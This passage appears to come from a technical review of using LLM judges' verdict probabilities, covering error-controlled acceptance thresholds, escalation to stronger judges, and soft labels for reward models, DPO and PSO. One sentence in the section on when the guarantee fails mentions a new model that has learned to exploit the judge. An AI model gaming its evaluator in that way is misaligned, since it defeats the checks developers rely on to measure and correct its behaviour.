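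To set the threshold, SCOPE needs comparisons with human labels. For a target error rate α, each accepted verdict adds 1 − α to a running total if it is wrong and subtracts α if it is right. SCOPE uses the most permissive threshold at which the total is −1 or lower. With n accepted verdicts, this means

number of errors ≤ αn − 1

At a target error rate of 10%, 200 accepted verdicts may include at most 19 errors, and 100 may include at most 9. Fewer than ten accepted verdicts are not enough, even if all of them are correct. The −1 keeps the labelled verdicts from using up the whole error allowance, which leaves room for an error on the next one. A new verdict adds at most 1 − α, which is less than 1, so the total stays below zero even if that verdict is wrong.

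Badshah and colleagues tested four open models from 2024 on 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks, using half of each set to choose the threshold. With a target error rate of 0.10, the average error rate among accepted verdicts over 1,000 random splits was between 0.097 and 0.099 in every case. The table shows how many verdicts SCOPE accepted on two of the benchmarks. Its error rates are for judging every pair in a single order.

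| Judge | MT-Bench, errors | MT-Bench, accepted | RewardBench, errors | RewardBench, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9% | 24.6% | 24.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.8% | 50.4% | 15.0% | 89.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.7% | 50.2% | 12.0% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.5% | 54.3% | 13.4% | 93.5% |

Accepting every verdict with a single-order probability above 0.9 would have kept 91% of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts on MT-Bench, but a quarter of those would have been wrong. With a stricter error target of 5%, SCOPE accepted only 1.8% of Qwen's verdicts and 7.2% of Llama's.

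The paper reports that SCOPE accepts up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as the baselines. This figure seems to come from Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, where a threshold fitted to single-order probabilities without the −1 accepted 10.2% of verdicts and still missed the target, with an error rate of 0.116. Since the −1 can only make SCOPE stricter, the gain must come from averaging the probabilities from both orders. But for Qwen2.5-14B on the same benchmark, this simpler method accepted more verdicts than SCOPE, although it again missed the target.

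SCOPE doesn't need a calibrated judge, because it uses the labels to set the threshold. Qwen2.5-32B's order-averaged probabilities had an ECE of 0.17 on MT-Bench, and the error rate still met the target. SCOPE does need confidence scores that are generally higher for correct verdicts than for wrong ones. On MT-Bench, Llama-3.1-70B's stated confidence had a lower ECE than its order-averaged probability (0.096 against 0.145), but the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.48, about chance, against 0.74 for the probability, so it would be useless for choosing which verdicts to accept.

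### When the guarantee fails

SCOPE's guarantee assumes that the labelled pairs and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the combined set is equally likely. Random samples from the same pool meet this condition. A different mix of prompts breaks it, and so can responses from a new model, especially one that has learned to exploit the judge. If the developer changes the template or the judge, the old threshold no longer applies.

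Suppose accepted verdicts are wrong 5% of the time on easy pairs and 20% of the time on hard ones. If 70% of the accepted verdicts in the labelled sample are on easy pairs, the overall error rate is 9.5%, within the target. If only 30% of the accepted verdicts in later use are on easy pairs, the overall rate rises to 15.5%, although the judge hasn't changed. The guarantee covers the overall error rate and not the rate for each kind of pair, so 20% of accepted verdicts on hard pairs are wrong even when the target is met. The experiments also excluded ties, so the measured error rates don't cover pairs that people consider equally good.

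Even when the pairs are exchangeable, the limit holds only on average over possible labelled samples. The error rates averaged just under the 0.10 limit, so many individual splits must have exceeded it. A developer usually has only one labelled sample and can't know whether its error rate will be above or below the limit.

### Learning a better order

A stricter rule can give a guarantee that holds for most labelled samples, not just on average. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) builds on such a rule, which Jung, Brahman and Choi published in 2025. The rule starts at a very high confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and calculates an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement with people among the verdicts above it. If the limit is within the target, the rule tries the next lower threshold, stopping at the first failure. With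 a target of 10% and 90% certainty, 100 accepted verdicts may include only 5 errors, compared with 9 under SCOPE.

Stopping at the first failure works well only if more confident verdicts are more often right. Jin and colleagues show that GPT-4's agreement with people doesn't always rise with its confidence. A few errors among the most confident verdicts can then end the search early, even if a lower threshold would have met the target. This mainly reduces the number of accepted verdicts. If the developer fixes the list of thresholds in advance, they will accept too many errors only if the first unsafe threshold passes its own test, which is unlikely whatever the order. The guarantee therefore doesn't require agreement to rise steadily with confidence, although Jin and colleagues describe it as relying on this.

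To rank verdicts more accurately by confidence, Jin and colleagues train a separate confidence estimator. They imitate several human annotators by putting examples of each one's labels in the judge's prompt, and repeat the query with every subset of those examples. A small neural network turns the resulting probabilities into one confidence value. Training penalises the network unless verdicts that match the human label get higher confidence than verdicts that don't, by at least a margin γ. With γ = 0.1, a confidence of 0.85 for a matching verdict and 0.80 for a non-matching one still incurs a penalty, even though the two are in the right order.

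A larger margin is harder to achieve on the training data, but the paper proves that it tightens the bound on ranking errors on new data. The method therefore adjusts γ during training to balance these two effects. The researchers report that, across several datasets and judges, the estimator ranks verdicts better than common confidence scores and the stopping rule meets its target more often when it uses the estimator.

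Unlike temperature scaling, this can improve discrimination, but it takes many queries. With five imitated annotators and five examples each, there are 5 × 31 = 155 subsets, so each comparison would take 155 queries, compared with two for SCOPE.

### Escalating to a stronger judge

A developer can pass doubtful pairs to a better judge instead of leaving them without a verdict. Li and colleagues tested this with JEV as the first judge and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the second. JEV costs about $0.04 per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 about $12. JEV's verdict stands if its order-averaged probability for the winner reaches a threshold. Otherwise, GPT-6 judges the pair without seeing JEV's answer, and GPT-6's verdict is final.

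The researchers chose the threshold on 96 labelled pairs. They took 0.9, the lowest threshold at which the combination was at most two percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 alone, and applied it unchanged to 1,610 other pairs.

| Test pairs | JEV alone | Combination | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 27% |
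| JudgeBench | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 67% |

The combination beat GPT-6 on RewardBench because the two judges make different mistakes and JEV makes most of its mistakes when its confidence is low. On JudgeBench it saved much less because JEV was unsure about most pairs.

The same selection rule failed with a different second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. It chose a threshold of 0.7, which lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench, probably because only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs came from that benchmark. When the researchers repeatedly drew new labelled samples for the combination with GPT-6, the rule lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of draws, however many labels it had.

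A more cautious rule allows for sampling error. For each labelled pair, let d be 1 if only the combination is right, −1 if only the stronger judge is right, and 0 otherwise. The rule accepts a threshold only if

mean(d) − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

where s is the standard deviation of d and n the number of labels. With 96 labels, this reduced the share of bad draws to about 5%, and a separate threshold for each benchmark reduced it to 0.6%.

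The researchers then tested this rule on two new sets of pairs with checkable answers, using 100 labels to choose each threshold. On the remaining 570 pairs, JEV alone was right 76.1% of the time, while the combination and GPT-6 alone both reached 90.2%. The rule escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost, which is reasonable for a first judge this weak. SCOPE limits the absolute error rate, but this procedure only keeps the combination close to the stronger judge, so any errors that both judges make remain.

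Escalation also fails when the first judge is confidently wrong. Among JEV's RM-Bench verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, 1.5% were wrong when the better answer was more elaborately written, and 7.9% were wrong when the worse answer was. A threshold of 0.99 would have matched GPT-6's accuracy on those harder pairs, but only by escalating 76% of them. When JEV had to detect false statements in 200 general responses without a reference text, its average confidence was 0.91 and its AUROC was 0.498, so no threshold could have separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

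## Using the probability as a training target

Developers also use a judge's probability to train another model, as a soft label (a training target between 0 and 1), a reward, or a weight that sets how much a pair counts. An error in the probability then changes what the new model learns, even if the judge's verdict is right.

### Soft labels for a reward model

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels of harm. The assistant wrote two responses to each of 182,831 prompts, and a pretrained language model judged each pair. The judge's prompt contained the conversation, one of 16 written principles drawn at random, and the two responses as options "(A)" and "(B)". The researchers rescaled the judge's probabilities for the two options to sum to 1 and used them as labels. They trained a reward model on these labels and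 on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it to train the assistant by reinforcement learning.

If p is the soft label for response A, the reward model's loss on the pair is

L = −p log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) log σ(r_B − r_A)

The loss is lowest when the score gap r_A − r_B equals the log-odds of p. For a label of 0.73, that gap is about 1, and training narrows any larger gap. A hard label would round both 0.73 and 0.51 up to 1, and training would keep widening the gap. In principle, one soft label can replace many hard labels on similar pairs, but only if the judge's probability is accurate. A soft label of 0.98 from a judge that is right 61% of the time, as in Landesberg's data, is hardly better than a hard label.

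Bai and colleagues found that soft labels led to much better results than hard ones, though they report this as a qualitative impression, without numbers. They suspected that the soft labels worked better because they were fairly well calibrated, and their calibration plot supports this. It compares a 52-billion-parameter judge's labels with the right answers to comparison questions they wrote to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and they describe the match as reasonably good. But those questions have an intended answer, while each training pair was two attempts by the same assistant, which may be harder to tell apart.

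When the judge reasoned first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Limiting them to 0.20–0.80 helped slightly, and limiting them to 0.40–0.60 helped more. Without a limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

The limit of 0.60 removes nearly all information about strength. If every label starts near 0 or 1, every label ends at 0.40 or 0.60, which is the same as label smoothing with ε = 0.4. The limit also shrinks the scale of the reward. A label of 0.99 corresponds to a score gap of 4.6, and a label of 0.60 to a gap of 0.41. Reinforcement learning balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a gap eleven times smaller gives the assistant a much weaker incentive to move. This probably explains the milder responses better than any gain in label accuracy.

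Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used soft labels for summaries as well as dialogue. Google's PaLM 2 L judged each pair in both orders, and they trained a smaller reward model on the average of the two probabilities. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% when the reward model was trained on human labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference is statistically significant. The researchers chose soft labels because they carry more information than hard ones, but the comparison changes both the source and the form of the labels, so it can't show how much using soft labels helped.

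They also tried averaging the probabilities over several reasoning chains, which should give better soft labels than a single chain, but agreement with human preferences fell. Bai and colleagues found a small gain in accuracy from averaging five chains. Both tests measured only whether the judge favoured the right response, so neither can show whether averaging made the labels more accurate measures of preference strength.

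### Log-odds and probabilities as a reward

A developer can also skip the reward model and use the judge's output as the reward. Mahan and colleagues start from the common practice of subtracting the reward of a fixed reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the result is the log-odds of beating that reference:

r(y) − r(y_ref) = log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that response y beats the reference response y_ref. A generative judge's log-odds could therefore replace the difference between two scalar rewards. Mahan and colleagues present this as a theoretical connection, and their experiments examine only the judge's accuracy, not a model trained on this reward. GRAM uses p itself, and a third option is its logarithm.

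| Probability of beating the reference | log p | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −3.00 | −2.94 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | 2.94 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | −0.001 | 6.91 |

If the reward is the log-odds of the judge's probability p, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much reward as raising it from 0.50 to 0.91, whereas the same increase adds almost nothing if the reward is p or log p. An overconfident judge therefore distorts a log-odds reward the most. If a judge's log-odds are nine times too large, training on them has the same effect as dividing the penalty for diverging from the starting model by nine.

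One advantage of log-odds is that the developer can sometimes judge each pair in only one order. If the new response always comes first and position adds a constant bonus to the log-odds, every response to a prompt gets the same bonus, which cancels when algorithms such as GRPO compare those responses. The bonus doesn't cancel with p or log p, because both flatten near p = 1.

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) tests log p as a reward, although not for preferences. A small student model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered questions, and a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged whether it had written each answer itself. The reward was the log-probability of the token for "yes". The student's accuracy on new questions rose by 5.4 to 13.0 percentage points across common sense, mathematics, programming and database queries. The researchers also tried several other functions of the same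 probability as the reward, and log p gave the largest improvement. The result shows that the probability of a single token can guide reinforcement learning, but a judgment about authorship may behave differently from a comparison of quality.

In Lee and colleagues' direct method, the judge grades a response from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the possible grades, weighted by the judge's probability for each and rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Human evaluators preferred this method's summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a method that trained a reward model on the same small judge's comparisons. One likely reason is that the reward model learns from responses written before the writing model is trained and becomes outdated as that model changes, while the judge grades each new response directly.

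A finer reward doesn't always help. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a rating from 0 to 10 led to better results than a true-or-false verdict in 10 of 16 matched comparisons. The rating did better in seven of the eight comparisons that used GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, but in only three of the other eight. Ratings produced fewer ties, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses that all have the same reward. But breaking a tie helps only if the judge gives the better response the higher rating.

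### Soft labels inside DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, so a soft label acts directly on the model that writes the responses. Let h be the difference between the two responses' DPO rewards, and let u = σ(h) be the probability that the writing model implicitly gives the winner. Ordinary DPO minimises −log u. The soft version, known as conservative DPO, minimises

−p log u − (1 − p) log(1 − u)

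The loss has the same form as for a reward model, but minimising it can leave the trained model more likely to write the worse response. Suppose the judge gives the winner a probability of 0.6, and β is 0.1. The loss is lowest when the trained model's ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's is (0.6 / 0.4)^10, or about 58, times the reference model's ratio. If the reference model was 1,000 times as likely to write the loser as the winner, the trained model is still about 17 times as likely to write the loser, even though it has matched the judge's probability exactly. A reward model fitted to the same label would also score the winner only slightly higher, but the reinforcement learning that follows can keep shifting the trained model towards the higher-scoring response.

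*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives evidence that this matters. The researchers took order-averaged probabilities from PaLM 2-L as soft labels and rounded the same probabilities to get hard labels for ordinary DPO. They also proposed a new loss that multiplies h by 2p − 1:

−log σ((2p − 1) h)

The factor is zero at p = 0.5, so the pair has no effect, and at p = 1 the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. Between these values, each pair effectively gets its own β. This relaxes the assumption that every preference is equally decisive, which *MixDPO* criticises.

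The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to GPT-4's. Plasma Plan is a dataset of everyday plans, such as how to see a film. The researchers built its pairs so that many labels would be moderate, and one version excludes pairs with labels of 0.8 or more.

| Training data | DPO, hard labels | Conservative DPO | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 16.2% | 16.1% | 19.8% |
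| Anthropic Harmless | 41.0% | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| Plasma Plan | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |
| Plasma Plan, no high labels | 67.6% | 44.6% | 72.4% |

Conservative DPO did far worse than ordinary DPO at writing good responses where moderate labels were common. Yet on average it was the best of the three methods at predicting which of two plans the judge would prefer, while ordinary DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% on familiar pairs to 61.6% on pairs with GPT-4's plans. The researchers conclude that these are different goals, because a model that writes its most likely response benefits only if training makes a good response the most likely one. PaLM 2-L both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the figures aren't independent evidence that people would agree.

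A simpler way to use the probability is to multiply the standard DPO loss by a weight. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use 2p − 1, so a pair with p = 0.5 gets a weight of 0 and a pair with p = 0.95 gets 0.9. Their annotators are scalar reward models with at most half a billion parameters, not generative judges, but the weight would also work with a judgment-token probability. The next table compares the methods for a pair with p = 0.6. The numbers show how strongly the loss pushes h upward, omitting the constant β, and negative numbers mean it pushes h back down.

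| Implicit probability u | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric averaging | Weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

At the start of training, when u is 0.5, all three methods that use the judge's probability push u up equally hard. Only conservative DPO stops at 0.6 and pushes u back down if it goes higher. The other two use the probability to weight each pair, without changing the direction of the update, so they need a judge whose probabilities rank pairs well but don't need those probabilities to be calibrated.

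Afzali and colleagues trained their annotators on human labels for 30% of the data, then had the annotators label the rest. They report that weighted DPO on these labels beat ordinary DPO on human labels, even when the annotator had seen only 20% of the human labels. Without weights, training on only the most confident 30% of the annotator's labels gave better results than training on all of them. Each result comes from a single training run, and a reward model scored the responses. They also call the weight well calibrated because it lies between 0 and 1, but a number can lie in that range without matching any observed frequency.

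*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gets its graded signal from a judge's scores instead of the judge's token probabilities. The judge scores each solution for correctness, efficiency and coherence, so sound reasoning with one arithmetic slip gets about 0.5 and a fundamentally flawed solution gets about 0.2. Unlike p, the difference between two scores measures how much better one solution is, at least on the judge's own scale.

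### Preference-Strength-aware Optimization

*Preference-Strength-Aware Self-Improving Alignment with Generative Preference Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, SIGIR 2025) presents the most direct attempt to train on judgment-token probabilities as preference strength, a method called Preference-Strength-aware Optimization (PSO). In PSO, one language model writes responses, judges them, and learns from its own judgments.

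Earlier self-improvement methods used pointwise grading, and Zhai and colleagues begin by showing that it can work badly. They had four models grade MT-Bench responses one at a time and compared the grades with human preferences. The last column, calculated from their figures, counts only the pairs in which the two responses received different grades.

| Judge | Correct | Wrong winner | Tie | Unreadable | Correct if it named a winner |
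|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.2% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 48.5% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 31.2% | 11.4% | 30.8% | 26.6% | 73% |
| Llama-2-70B | 20.0% | 9.3% | 31.4% | 39.3% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.7% | 11.6% | 25.5% | 7.2% | 83% |

Llama-3-8B's error rate of 79.8% comes mostly from wrongly formatted outputs and false ties, neither of which is inherent in pointwise grading. Reading the probabilities of the grade tokens would avoid the format failures, and using the probability-weighted mean grade breaks most ties, as Wang, Zhang and Choi showed. The comparison therefore reflects the difference between written verdicts and token probabilities more than the difference between pointwise grading and pairwise comparison.

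PSO asks the model to choose between two responses and ends the prompt with the word "RESPONSE", so that the next token should be "A" or "B". For each prompt, the model writes five responses, which make ten pairs. It judges each pair in both orders, and the preference strength p is the winner's probability averaged over the two orders. Only the pair with the highest p goes into the training data.

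Zhai and colleagues found these strengths too low, which they call excessive caution, and raised them with a linear stretch:

p′ = η + (p − 0.5) × (1 − η) / 0.5

The scaling factor η lies between 0.5, which changes nothing, and 1, which makes every label hard. With η = 0.7, a strength of 0.6 becomes 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.76.

The loss is then the conservative DPO loss, with the stretched strength p′ as the soft label. For each pair, the gradient of PSO's loss is proportional to u − p′, while that of ordinary DPO is proportional to u − 1. If p′ is 0.76, PSO's factor starts at −0.26, when u is 0.50, and training raises u. The factor is zero when u reaches 0.76, and if u reaches 0.90 it is 0.14, so training lowers u. Ordinary DPO's factor starts at −0.50 and is still −0.10 when u is 0.90, so training continues to raise u. Zhai and colleagues argue that stopping at a target specific to each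 pair prevents overfitting, since ordinary DPO would stop only at an infinite gap.

### What the stretch does

Zhai and colleagues call the stretch a calibration, but they don't fit it to human choices. Temperature scaling, which does use labels, leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged. The stretch with η = 0.7 turns 0.5 into 0.7, so a pair the judge scores as even becomes a clear preference. The target for response A also jumps from about 0.30 to about 0.70 as its strength rises from 0.499 to 0.501, because the winner changes.

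Rearranging the formula gives another way to understand it:

p′ = (2η − 1) × 1 + (2 − 2η) × p

The new target is a weighted average of the hard label and the original strength. With η = 0.7, the hard label has a weight of 0.4 and the original strength has a weight of 0.6. Because the loss is linear in the target, PSO's loss is the same weighted average of the ordinary DPO loss and the conservative DPO loss. Raising η therefore makes PSO more like ordinary DPO, whether or not the new targets are closer to human frequencies. The paper doesn't state which η it used for its main results or how the researchers chose it.

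The caution may come from averaging over the two orders, though this is an inference, since the paper doesn't report the strengths for each order separately. Position bias pulls the averaged probability towards 0.5, and Wang, Zhang and Choi found a strong bias in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. In the earlier example, a position bonus of 3 lowered the averaged probability from 0.88 to 0.63. The stretch with η = 0.7 raises 0.63 to 0.78, which is still too low, and raises real ties far too much. Averaging the log-odds would avoid both errors if the bonus is constant.

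The low strengths could also be correct, since all five responses come from the same model and many pairs may really be close. Comparing the probabilities in each order would help distinguish these explanations. If both orders give about 0.6, the judge's preference is weak. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.27, position bias is making the preference look weaker than it is.

### A gap in the derivation

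Zhai and colleagues derive their loss from the goal of producing responses that people prefer to those of the initial model, with the usual penalty for moving away from that model. Let w(y) be the probability that people prefer response y to a random response from the initial model. The best possible model then satisfies

π*(y|x) ∝ π_init(y|x) × exp(w(y) / β)

For two responses y_h and y_l, the best model's implicit probability is therefore

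u = σ(w(y_h) − w(y_l))

The derivation then treats u as the probability that people prefer y_h to y_l, and PSO estimates it with the stretched strength, but u is not that probability. Both values of w lie between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1, and u lies between σ(−1) ≈ 0.27 and σ(1) ≈ 0.73. If y_h would beat 90% of the initial model's responses and y_l would beat 30%, u is σ(0.6) ≈ 0.65, even if everyone prefers y_h when they see the two together.

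The example target of 0.76 is above this ceiling, and so is every target if η is higher than 0.73. A model that reaches such a target can't be the best model for the stated goal. The loss has a better justification in the standard derivation of DPO, where the goal is to maximise a Bradley–Terry reward. Differences in that reward have no upper limit, and the best model's u equals the probability that people prefer one response to the other. The error therefore affects the explanation of PSO but not its experimental results.

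### PSO's results

Zhai and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback without its preference labels. They tested it on AlpacaEval-2, where a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and on Arena-Hard, which has 500 mostly technical questions. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval-2 corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

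| Model | AlpacaEval-2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.92% | 20.6% |
| Self-Judge | 36.56% | 27.6% |
| Self-Rewarding, four rounds | 35.49% | 27.3% |
| Meta-Rewarding, four rounds | 39.44% | 29.1% |
| PSO, one round | 43.66% | 29.2% |

Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding use pointwise grades, while Self-Judge uses a generative judge and ordinary DPO. PSO has a clear lead on AlpacaEval-2. On Arena-Hard, it leads Meta-Rewarding by 0.1 points, which is well within the 95% confidence interval of about ±2 points. However, PSO reaches this score in one round instead of four, and it doesn't need the initial examples of good judgments that Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding require.

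The more useful comparison is between versions of PSO, because it separates the effect of the judge from that of the strength.

| Judge and loss | AlpacaEval-2, length-controlled | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise grades, DPO | 28.22% | 2,197 |
| Pointwise grades, PSO loss | 30.05% | 2,158 |
| Judgment tokens, DPO | 41.71% | 2,275 |
| Judgment tokens, PSO loss, no stretch | 35.66% | 2,050 |
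| Judgment tokens, PSO loss, stretched | 43.66% | 1,993 |

Switching from grades to judgment tokens adds 13.5 points under ordinary DPO. Using the raw strength as a soft label then lowers the score by 6 points, which agrees with the poor results of conservative DPO on Plasma Plan. Only the stretched version beats ordinary DPO, by 2 points. That gain could be chance, because a win rate near 43% on 805 questions has a standard error of up to about 1.7 points, and the paper reports no repeated training runs for this test.

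The effect on length is more convincing. The full method's answers are 12% shorter than those from ordinary DPO, and the version without the stretch also writes shorter answers. Zhai and colleagues find that stronger preferences have smaller differences in length between winner and loser, so a loss that emphasises those pairs rewards length less. A soft target may also shorten answers by stopping training earlier, regardless of preference strength. The researchers could have tested this by giving every pair the same soft target. Their closest comparison is IPO, a relative of DPO that sets the same target gap for every pair. IPO also produced shorter answers but scored much lower, which suggests that varying the target between pairs helps, although IPO also differs in using a squared loss.

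The strength may contribute more by selecting pairs than by setting targets. Zhai and colleagues write that PSO needs no explicit filtering, yet they keep only the strongest of each prompt's ten pairs. Afzali and colleagues found that this kind of selection helps on its own, and the PSO experiments don't include a version with randomly chosen pairs. The highest of ten noisy estimates is usually too high, so selection may also inflate the strengths in the training data, even if the judge is too cautious on average.

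Zhai and colleagues also overstate two of their supporting results. They write that PSO with pointwise grades outperforms four rounds of Self-Rewarding, but they report 30.05% for PSO and 35.49% for Self-Rewarding. They also describe preference strength as a reliable indicator of agreement with human preferences. On MT-Bench, human labels did agree more often with stronger preferences. But when they repeated the analysis with other judges and datasets, they counted a verdict as correct if it matched a separate reward model. Those results show that two models agree more often on strong preferences, which could partly reflect shared biases.

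### Smaller models and unfamiliar topics

Zhai and colleagues also trained TinyLlama, a much smaller model, as a judge on human preferences from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They compared generative and scalar versions at different amounts of training data.

| Share of training data | 0% | 2% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 41% | 53% | 56% | 62% | 62% |
| Generative judge | 45% | 57% | 61% | 66% | 70% |

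The generative judge trained on a tenth of the data was almost as accurate as the scalar model trained on all of it, which supports keeping the language model's output layer. This comparison tests only the accuracy of the verdicts, not whether the probability measures preference strength. The accuracies without training are hard to interpret, because an untrained model should get about half the pairs right.

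The best evidence for the PSO loss comes from using this judge to improve TinyLlama's own responses on two topics outside the judge's training data, baking and academic life, drawn from two Reddit forums. GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's responses with those of a version trained only to imitate example responses.

| Method | Helpfulness data | Baking | Academic life |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on existing human preferences | 59% | 31% | 43% |
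| Self-Judge | 63% | 43% | 47% |
| PSO | 73% | 75% | 70% |

Self-Judge also uses a generative judge but trains with ordinary DPO. Its responses lost to the imitation-only model's on both new topics, while PSO's clearly won. The researchers repeated the experiments with four random seeds, and a separate reward model also scored PSO's responses highest. A lead of 23 to 32 points is much harder to attribute to chance than the 2-point lead on AlpacaEval-2. But the methods may also differ in how they choose pairs, and the judge here had learned from human preferences, unlike the untrained Llama judge. An experiment to isolate the effect of preference strength would keep the judge and the selected pairs the same and change only the training target.
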